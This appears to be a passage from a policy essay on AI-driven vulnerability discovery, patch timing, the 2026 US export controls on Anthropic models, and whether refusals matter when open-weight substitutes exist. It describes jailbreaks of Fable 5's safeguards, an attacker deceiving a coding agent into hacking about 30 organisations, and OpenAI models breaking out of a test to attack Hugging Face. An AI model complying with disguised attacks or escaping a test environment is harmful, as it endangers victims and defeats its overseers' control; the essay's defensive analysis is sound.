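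Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It responded with a service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. VulnCheck objects that this moves the work onto the people Glasswing was meant to help. The service is opt-in, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send everything. But in November Anthropic had to lower its count of reported findings because many duplicated one another, so some maintainers had probably spent time on the same flaw twice.

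Other maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design repairs. Slowing down would reduce their workload, but somebody else may find a flaw while Anthropic waits to report it. Garrity found 18 cases in which a project had repaired the flaw before Anthropic reported it, so someone else had found it first, evidently without hostile intent. Money could pay for more of the maintainers' time, but the $35 million that Anthropic promised in August for open-source security takes the form of credits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

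### What a repair tells an attacker

While a flaw is secret, an attacker has to search the whole program for it. A repair changes the code where the flaw was, so anyone who can compare the old and new versions has much less to search. The vendor cannot avoid this, because users need the new version to protect themselves. Developers usually withhold the details of a flaw for about 45 days after releasing the repair, which gives users time to install it, but the changed code is already available.

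A repair helps users only once they install it, and until then it may put them in more danger. For example, two organisations might run the same flawed program, with one installing repairs in 2 days and the other in 60. While the flaw is secret, each faces a 0.01 per cent chance per day that an attacker will discover it independently and use it against them. If nobody repaired the program, it would stay in use for another 1,000 days. Once the repair is public, the daily chance of attack rises to 0.2 per cent for anyone who has not installed it.

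| | Chance of a break-in if the flaw stays secret for 1,000 days | Chance of a break-in after a public repair |
|---|---|---|
| Installs in 2 days | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| Installs in 60 days | 9.5% | 11.3% |

The average risk falls by more than a third, but the slow organisation is worse off. With these numbers, the repair makes an organisation safer only if the organisation installs it within about 50 days. This harm differs from displacement because it doesn't require attackers to give up on the fast organisation, although displacement could add to it.

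AI can make the repair better or worse for the slow organisation. If attackers with AI were twice as likely to discover the secret flaw, leaving it alone would give each organisation an 18 per cent chance of a break-in, and even the slow one would gain from the repair. If AI instead doubled the daily danger after publication, the slow organisation's risk would rise to 21 per cent. Both changes are probably under way, and nobody has measured which is larger.

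Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 141 flaws that attackers used in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Google attributes the increase to the rapid use of flaws that were already public, not to a flood of new zero-days. It thinks attackers may find it easier to use AI to analyse repairs and announcements than to look for unknown flaws.

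In one of Google's examples, a defender, the company Hacktron AI, used an AI research agent to find a serious flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven days. A customer who installed the repair in two days was protected before any of the attacks Google saw, while one who took two months was exposed to all six groups.

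### How late repairs arrive

The slow organisation in the example is faster than most real ones. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days to repair other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data are from February 2026, before Mythos and the autumn's record volumes, so delays may have changed since.

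*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports a second, worse-looking measurement. Across 1,293 firms, between 86 and 97 per cent of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old. This exaggerates the typical delay, because flaws that firms repair quickly drop out of the count, but it does show that many firms have a large backlog of old flaws.

Two recent measurements of how soon attacks follow a flaw's publication differ widely. *What 500,000 servers saw* (CrowdSec, 2026) draws on servers that run the company's security software. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) uses the American government's catalogue of exploited flaws.

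| Time since publication | Flaws already under attack: CrowdSec (332 flaws) | Flaws with confirmed exploitation: Heaton (1,656 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| One day (CrowdSec) or same day (Heaton) | 36% | 13% |
| 7 days | 63% | 23% |
| 30 days | 85% | 30% |

Heaton's median is 272 days, and 47 per cent of the flaws he studied took more than a year. CrowdSec tracked flaws only from late 2024 to mid-2026, too short a period to capture many long delays. The government catalogue is biased towards long delays, because it began in 2021 and contains many older flaws, and because official confirmation can come well after the first attack. CrowdSec's figures are probably the better guide to when attacks on a flaw published today will begin. Heaton's figures show that old flaws can remain useful to attackers for a long time.

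In CrowdSec's data, an organisation that installs repairs within two days could do so before the first attack for at most 64 per cent of these flaws, compared with at most 15 per cent for one that takes 60 days. Even the best-run company cannot prevent every attack by installing repairs quickly. Pesoli and colleagues cite a VulnCheck finding that 29 per cent of the flaws first known to be exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were published.

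Large companies can also be slow to install repairs. The IT Nerd's *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,300 security leaders. Of those at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 66 per cent admitted to knowingly leaving critical vulnerabilities unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27 per cent at companies with under $250 million. These figures cover only what respondents knew about, and a company with no security staff may not know what it has left open. Large companies also run far more software. They mostly cited disruption and competing business priorities as their reasons, while 59 per cent of the smaller companies had trouble testing repairs.

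Hospitals have good reason to test repairs before installing them. The CrowdStrike outage showed the damage an untested update can do, and a hospital that installs every repair within two days takes on some of that risk. The monthly volume of repairs makes it harder to choose between testing and installing quickly. Microsoft bundles many of its repairs together, so 1,413 repairs do not mean 1,413 installations, but a larger bundle changes more code and gives a small team more to check. Large firms also struggle to keep up. *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of large enterprises shelved or closed findings they had not confirmed.

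### A small share of a growing total

VulnCheck had counted 93,450 flaws published in 2026 by 9 November, and Google's monthly count rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The usual reply to alarm about this volume is that attackers ignore nearly all of these flaws. By the end of 2025, attackers were known to have used only about 1 per cent of the flaws published that year, according to a VulnCheck report that Pesoli and colleagues cite. They are known to have used two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic.

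This is a good reason not to expect 90,000 new ways into every hospital. It is less reassuring for organisations that install repairs slowly, because a steady share of a growing total is a growing number. If the share stayed at 1 per cent, attackers would use 500 flaws a year if there were 50,000, and 1,000 if there were 100,000. Google's count of exploited flaws, which uses a narrower definition, rose from about 10.5 a month in 2025 to about 18 in 2026. Heaton's long delays suggest that the share for recent flaws will also rise as attackers start using more of them.

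Because attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, defenders who can tell which ones are likely to be exploited benefit most. Microsoft researchers Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, find that real attacks concentrate in a small group of high-impact flaws. They advise defenders to rank flaws by how likely attackers are to use them, how exposed the affected system is and how far the damage could spread. A firm that does this well can install a few repairs in two days and leave the rest for later. But it needs an accurate list of its systems and someone to read the warnings, and organizations that install repairs slowly are often short of both.

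A better reason for optimism is that once an organisation installs a repair, that flaw is gone for good, whatever attackers learn about it later. If AI finds most of the serious flaws in a program and developers also use it to check new code before release, the supply of flaws should eventually shrink. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever after a "critical window of risk", and Anthropic expects much the same.

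How long that window lasts depends on who has to install the repair. It may last a few days per flaw for a Firefox user whose browser updates itself. A hospital with a scanner whose maker no longer supplies repairs stays exposed until it replaces the scanner, and each published flaw in the scanner's software makes it a little easier to attack. A quarter of the flaws in Heaton's data took nearly four years or more to reach confirmed exploitation, so the owners of such machines cannot count on attackers losing interest.

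### Whether slow installers are worse off

Nobody has yet shown that the surge in repairs has harmed slow installers overall. Google's figures fit that explanation, but they count flaws rather than victims, and attacks on published flaws could have become more common simply because AI made all attacks easier. The figures also leave out a way that slow installers may benefit: they eventually install many of the repairs, and are then safe from attackers who would have found those flaws later.

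A convincing study would compare slow installers whose vendors used AI to find and publish far more flaws in 2026 with slow installers of similar products whose vendors did not. If break-ins rose more in the first group, and fast installers of the same products saw no such rise, the published repairs would be the likely cause. The study would have to count every successful break-in, including those through stolen passwords, because an attacker who uses a published flaw this year might have got in another way last year. It would also need to run for several years, long enough for the benefit of late installation to appear. Insurers may be best placed to do it, if their claims files record which flaw the intruder used and how long a repair had been available.

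## Government limits on who may use defensive AI

An organisation with enough staff to find and repair flaws can still lose the AI model that speeds up the work if a government decides the model is too dangerous for foreigners to use. The United States decided this about two Anthropic models in June 2026. It wanted to keep them from hostile intelligence services, but allied governments and American companies also lost access.

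### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing members. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

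On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. American citizens and lawful residents were exempt. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

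The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept working. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to the recall of a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Parts of the National Security Agency, America's own electronic intelligence service, also lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But the letter named only the two new models. Some Glasswing members, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

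Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, many of them large American companies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days. Mythos 5 returned only to some American organisations at first, while Anthropic and the government discussed access for the other Glasswing members, including foreign ones.

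In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on rules for these and future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its promises.

The legal basis for the order is uncertain. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the same should hold for an AI model, because the user receives answers, not the model itself. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but a lawsuit is little help to a defender who needs the model that week. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress in July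 that no other agency had to review the order beforehand.

### What attackers and defenders lost

The order could keep from attackers only the capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if the result is right, blocking Amazon's technique kept almost nothing from attackers.

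The government also had to consider techniques that nobody had found yet. Anthropic thinks someone will probably one day find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, such a method could give any Fable 5 customer something close to Mythos 5. A short suspension to check the safeguards was therefore easier to defend than the Amazon findings alone suggest. The suspension also led to a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

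More than 100 security experts asked Washington to lift the ban because it could weaken defenders, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The immediate loss was probably modest. Fable 5's safeguards already blocked many requests to find vulnerabilities, so most security teams lost a good general assistant rather than a specialised defensive tool. Mythos 5 was the more serious loss, but it had been available to its users for only three days. Nobody has shown that break-ins increased during the 19-day suspension, which was too short to tell.

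The lasting effect is on how foreign organisations plan. A hospital or power company that builds its defences around an American model now knows that it can lose access in an evening, for reasons unrelated to anything it has done.

### How the damage can return

A longer restriction could harm the country that imposes it. Suppose that withholding a model from foreign attackers saves that country $10 million a month and saves its allies $4 million. But the allies' defenders also lose the model, which causes $20 million of extra damage a month. If all that damage stays abroad, the restricting country gains $10 million and its allies lose a net $16 million. Total harm rises by $6 million, but the restricting government sees only its own country's gain.

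If 30 per cent of the extra damage returns through shared software and suppliers, the restricting country's gain falls to $4 million. If more than half returns, the policy leaves the country worse off. The result also depends on how easily attackers can find a substitute. If other models give attackers 80 per cent of what they lost, the restriction saves the country only $2 million before any damage returns, and a 30 per cent return leaves the country $4 million worse off.

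If a European company misses a flaw in a product that American banks use, the damage could come back to the United States. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made this point at the G7 summit days after the order: "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected" (quoted in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026).

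Exempting allied defenders would avoid much of this damage while still withholding the model from most attackers. Each exemption would add another place the model could leak from, so exemptions make most sense for suppliers whose software many others run. A worldwide ban was an especially blunt way to stop Chinese and Russian users, since Anthropic's terms already excluded firms from both countries. It also stopped people who had lied about who they were, but only by shutting out everyone else.

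### Guarding one country and weakening the attacker

In *Global Terrorism: Deterrence versus Pre-emption* (2006), the economists Todd Sandler and Kevin Siqueira analyse a similar choice facing a country threatened by terrorism. It can guard its own territory, which pushes some attacks abroad, or act against the terrorists, which usually makes every possible target safer. They find that a country concerned only with harm at home guards too much. It also usually does too little against the terrorists, because other countries share the benefit without sharing the burden.

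As with the ten firms' protection, each country gains by guarding, but all of them can end up worse off when every country does it.

Acting against the terrorists has the opposite problem. Suppose an operation costs 8 and saves each of two countries 6. Together they would gain 4, but neither will pay 8 to save itself 6, so they would have to share the cost.

Withholding a model from attackers resembles a raid on a terrorist camp, because weakening an attacker helps protect every target. On this reasoning, governments would restrict dangerous models too little, since much of the benefit goes to other countries. Unlike a typical raid, however, the June order also took a defensive tool away from allies. The approved list of 26 June was closer to guarding, because it strengthened American organisations but not foreign ones. This could make the foreign organisations more attractive targets, though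 nobody has measured whether attackers shifted towards them.

Sandler and Siqueira also find that a country guards too little, rather than too much, when terrorists threaten its people abroad as well as at home. Guarding then pushes some attacks onto its own citizens abroad, and some of the people it protects at home are foreigners. American companies have customers, subsidiaries and suppliers in allied countries. The more the American government counts harm to those customers, subsidiaries and suppliers, the less it gains by giving the best defences only to organisations at home.

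### What a country without a leading AI developer can do

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity*, a University of Surrey analysis, that countries that depend on foreign AI models need to prepare for losing them. They write that access to the most capable AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. A foreign government can withdraw that access within days, while attackers keep similar abilities by using open-weight models or deceiving the companies that run closed ones.

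Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025. The group told Anthropic's coding agent that the work was defensive testing, then used the agent to attack about 30 organisations. The agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A country could therefore lose access to the best defensive tools and still face attackers who use them. Woodward and Rogoyski compare such a country to the trailing-edge organisations that Murphy and Stone described.

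They concede that this danger lies mostly in the future, because basic security failings still explain most successful intrusions. This both supports and weakens the case for restriction, because an ally whose main problem is unpatched servers loses little without an advanced model, and an attacker who can get in through an unpatched server gains little from one.

A better argument for restriction is that it gives defenders time. American limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s eventually failed because anyone could copy the software. Woodward and Rogoyski expect controls on AI to fail slowly too, and warn that an ally shut out for months or years would suffer real harm in the meantime. The same delay would hold back an adversary. The delay is worth imposing if defenders use it to repair their systems, which is another reason to let allied defenders keep the model.

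The cheapest of the proposed remedies is a guarantee of access. A dependent state would negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and compensation or other remedies if access ends. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme of this kind at their June summit, Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. A small state outside the G7 has less to bargain with and may have to accept conditions. In its AI agreement with the United States, for example, the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China.

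Guarantees can also be hard to believe. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because Washington could switch off GPS in a crisis. Lutnick's right to reimpose the June controls creates similar doubt about AI.

A state can protect itself against a broken promise by running a model on computers it controls. Open-weight models suit this purpose because no foreign government can switch off a copy the state has stored. The best of them trail the leading closed models by some months on cyber tasks, but much defensive work, such as sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which repairs are urgent, does not need the best model. The state should keep its own copy instead of relying on a website or a hosted service. In July, American officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and their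 developers may stop releasing new ones.

One copy of a model need not cost much to run. The developer of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 such chips costs $3–5 billion, so 64 would cost about $2–3 million at the same rate. Serving a whole government and its critical infrastructure costs far more, and requires people to operate the system and judge what the model can do.

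The table applies amounts from within their estimated ranges to two imaginary states, with one-off costs spread over five years.

| Purchase | Assumed cost | Yearly cost per person, 2 million people | Yearly cost per person, 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| National facility for running models | $100 million once | $10 | $200 |
| Testing models and training staff | $20 million a year | $10 | $200 |
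| Cluster for training a leading model | $4 billion once | $400 | $8,000 |

If the average income in both states is $10,000, the first two purchases together cost 0.2 per cent of income in the larger state and 4 per cent in the smaller one. The larger state could afford that, but the smaller one probably could not unless it bought a much more modest system or shared the cost. Ten such small states sharing one facility and one team would each pay $40 per person a year, or 0.4 per cent of income. Neither state could sensibly try to train a leading model, and the $4 billion excludes researchers and the replacement of ageing chips.

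Pooling also gives small states more weight in negotiations over access, but it recreates the original dependence on a smaller scale. The country that hosts the shared facility could cut off the others, and a failure at the facility would affect all of them at once. Members can reduce the risk of being cut off by keeping their own copies of the model and enough chips to run the most urgent work.

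Woodward and Rogoyski think that a state short of money would almost certainly get more protection today from improving the basic security of its critical infrastructure than from training a model. They do not compare this with running an existing model, which costs far less. Even so, a state that cannot install repairs on time will gain little from a model that finds more flaws. It would do better to pay first for staff to install repairs, who could keep working even if a foreign government cut off access to the model.

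## Refusing dangerous requests when other suppliers do not

AI developers regularly restrict their own products without any government order. This is private defence, like a shopkeeper's rule against selling knives to children, and it has the same weakness, because the customer can try another shop. An attacker whom one developer refuses can use a different tool against the same victim, whereas attackers in the earlier cases of displacement used the same method on a different victim.

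Locking down a model can mean several things:

- Refusals: the developer trains the model to decline certain requests.
- Filters: separate programs check requests and answers, and block those that look dangerous.
- Account bans: the developer watches for misuse and closes the accounts responsible.
- Rerouting: the service passes risky requests to a weaker model.
- Withholding: the developer gives the model only to chosen users, or to nobody.

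Filters, bans and rerouting work only while the developer controls access to the model. Developers lose that control when they release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that people who have the weights can often undo refusal training easily.

A refused user can give up, wait, try the same model again with a false story, or go to another supplier. The number of people who choose each option matters less than the harm each of them would have done. Suppose a developer refuses 90 amateurs who would each have caused $1,000 of damage and 10 professionals who would each have caused $500,000. If the amateurs all give up and the professionals all go to another supplier, the developer has stopped 90 per cent of the people but prevented less than 2 per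 cent of the harm.

### What a refusal prevents

A simple formula gives the benefit:

harm prevented = H × (1 − s) × T

H is the harm per month that the refused users would have done with the model, s is the share of that harm for which they have an adequate substitute, and T is the number of months before the remaining users find one too.

Suppose H is $10 million a month and T is six months, so the total harm is $60 million. If other suppliers would enable 20 per cent of that harm anyway, refusing prevents $48 million of it. If they would enable 80 per cent, refusing prevents $12 million.

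Refusals also turn away legitimate defenders, because a security tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words. Suppose the defenders who were turned away would have prevented $3 million of damage a month.

| | 20% substitution | 80% substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented over six months | $48 million | $12 million |
| Extra harm because defenders lack the model | $18 million | $18 million |
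| Net effect | $30 million gain | $6 million loss |

With these numbers, refusing stops being worthwhile once attackers can replace 70 per cent of what they lost. A longer T makes the gain or the loss larger but does not turn one into the other.

Defenders can switch too. If substitutes also covered 80 per cent of the defenders' loss, that loss would shrink to $3.6 million, and refusing would again be worthwhile, by $8.4 million. The result depends on which side switches more easily. Attackers probably do, since a hospital's lawyers may forbid a Chinese open-weight model and its staff may not know how to run one, while criminals don't need legal approval. But some defenders do switch. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used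 open-weight models to defend itself. Identity checks like OpenAI's also reduce the defenders' loss, and they help only those attackers who can fool them.

"Adequate" is the hardest word in the formula to define. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft scale from Anthropic that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent setup and without extra expert help. The same test suits refusals, because a refusal prevents nothing if the user can get an equivalent result from a public tool under those conditions.

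A model's ability depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Riegler and colleagues cite research in which the same model's pass rates on 89 tasks ranged from 20 to 80 per cent depending on the harness. An attacker who is refused by one supplier may therefore lose little by using a weaker model with a better harness.

### How soon substitutes arrive

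OpenAI, a second American developer, caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks, at least on some tests. Its GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert-level tasks in April 2026, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three.

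GPT-5.5 was a better alternative to Anthropic's model for defenders than for attackers. OpenAI gave approved defenders a version with fewer refusals, while attackers who switched from Anthropic faced OpenAI's safeguards. A second, equally careful developer can therefore reduce the harm that refusals do to defenders by giving them another supplier.

Open-weight models are the main concern, because attackers can run them without anybody's approval. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The benchmark's 41 tasks use known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models. It never reached the most serious result, which lets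 an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The two institutes also used the simulated company network, which has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six and seven times. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, and those closed models reached step 28.5. The security company Irregular found a similar limit in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the harder set of tasks.

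An attacker can partly make up for a success rate of one in ten by trying repeatedly, because attempts are cheap. If attempts are independent, ten of them give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with the best closed model. AISI estimates that an attempt of this length costs $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten would cost less than $500. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and nothing happened when the model set off an alert. On a real network, the first few failures might alert defenders. Repetition also doesn't help with tasks that a model never completes, such as the most serious exploits.

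Another way to measure substitutes is by the age of the closed models they match. Lee and Barry (2026) made this comparison for Epoch AI in October, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The newest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), came out in December and used three new simulated networks with stronger security.

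| Source and date | Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Models released January–September 2025 | Various | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months to release, 5 to downloadable weights |

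CAISI's separate assessment agrees with part of the July estimate, as it also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The estimates come from different tests, so they don't show whether the lag is shrinking from month to month, but AISI thinks it has broadly held since July. Even with a steady lag, attackers' position has changed a great deal, because the leading models are improving fast and the models attackers can download are improving at the same rate.

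Closed models have also become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network has stronger security controls than the earlier company network, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results show what the safeguards have to block.

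With a lag of about half a year, a refusal may be worth imposing at first and lifting later. In the earlier example, suppose substitutes would cause 20 per cent of the harm anyway for the first six months and 80 per cent afterwards. Refusing would bring a net gain of $5 million a month for six months and a net loss of $1 million a month after that. Like restricted access, strict refusals therefore make most sense for the newest abilities, and a developer can relax older ones as open-weight models catch up.

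The effect of a refusal has to be judged separately for each ability, because other suppliers lag further behind in some than in others. The Chinese developer Z.ai published its own scores for GLM-5.3 in August. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, the model scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. By then, refusing to help find flaws therefore withheld very little, but refusing to help write exploits still withheld something.

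Even there, an attacker may not need the best model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working one-click exploits. It did this for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Refusals by other suppliers would have done little to hinder an attacker who wanted to exploit the delay between a fix and its installation.

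### The least careful supplier

A substitute model must also comply with the request. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve good or bad ends, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests either. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

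Guarding each model separately does not guard the whole set, because a user can take a request that one model refuses to another. The least guarded model that is good enough for a particular attack sets the level of protection against it, as the lowest stretch of wall does against flooding on Hirshleifer's island. A careful developer can add a lot of protection until a careless rival has a comparable model, but very little after that.

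Chinese developers have taken some precautions. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, though, anyone had been able to download it for more than a month. Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This is a sensible precaution for an open-weight developer because it doesn't rely on refusals, which users can remove. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three networks. It might have done better with the data, but nobody has published that comparison.

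### Whether refused attackers move

There is good evidence that attackers could switch to another model, but little evidence that they do so after a ban. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviews the misuse that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe in their threat reports. Attackers mostly used the models to speed up familiar work such as gathering information, debugging malicious software and writing phishing messages. The review does not track whether banned users switched to another supplier.

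Some attackers use freely available tools. Happe and colleagues mention an attack in July 2026 that used an open-source harness to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance without human direction. In August, researchers at Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. But an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so neither case proves that the attackers used open-weight models or that a developer had first refused their requests.

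The best-documented attacker, a Chinese group, lied to Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 instead of using an open-weight model. Most of the group's tools were open-source, but it relied on that closed model. Open-weight models were then six to ten months behind closed ones, and lying may have been easier than making do with one of them. The group's choice is weak evidence of what a similar group would do in December 2026.

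Threat reports are poor evidence on switching because each developer sees only its own service. When it closes an account, it cannot tell whether the owner gave up, opened another account under a false name or downloaded a model. Any figure for s is a guess until developers pool the technical traces of banned users, such as their servers and malicious code, and check whether the same traces turn up in later attacks.

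A ban can also deprive defenders of information. Anthropic could detect the group in 2025 because the attack ran through its service. If a banned attacker moves to a downloaded model on a private computer, no developer can watch the next attack. A developer should therefore sometimes study an operation and warn its targets before closing the account, though this does not justify helping attackers.

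H may also be smaller than many people feared. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and that little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai released its weights. If so, attackers with such a model do less damage than expected, and a developer that refuses them prevents less. A run of critical vulnerabilities that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that the Firefox exploit works only if the victim visits the attacker's website, so finding it is one of several steps in an attack.

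His test was short and perhaps incomplete. Lee and Barry's estimate, counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, puts the model level with the best closed models of early 2026, just before Mythos Preview. The exploitation records also showed that many attacks come to light months after a flaw is published. The quiet first month is evidence against the immediate catastrophe some people had predicted, but not against a steady rise in break-ins.

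### Learning from a guarded model

Other models can also gain restricted abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A rival can do this without the stronger model's weights if it has enough access to collect those answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

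The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing exploits. This is a plausible guess, because a model trained on another model's answers can copy only what that model will write, and the leading public models refuse many requests for exploits. If it is right, refusals would prevent more harm than the formula suggests, because they would delay the substitutes as well as stopping the developer's own users. In the example, increasing T from six months to eight would raise the harm prevented at 20 per cent substitution from $48 million to $64 million.

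The delay is unreliable. GLM-5.3 did much better on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, which had been released only two months earlier, and Z.ai says the newer model's cyber abilities emerged during the later stages of training. General programming skill, which every developer wants to sell, probably carries over to writing exploits. A developer that withholds a model altogether gives outsiders nothing to copy, but it also gives up the income and leaves most defenders without the model.

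### The same problem in DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order have faced this problem for longer. A laboratory sends a genetic sequence online, and the company makes the DNA and mails it back. A few sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus, so careful companies check each order against a database of such sequences and check who the customer is.

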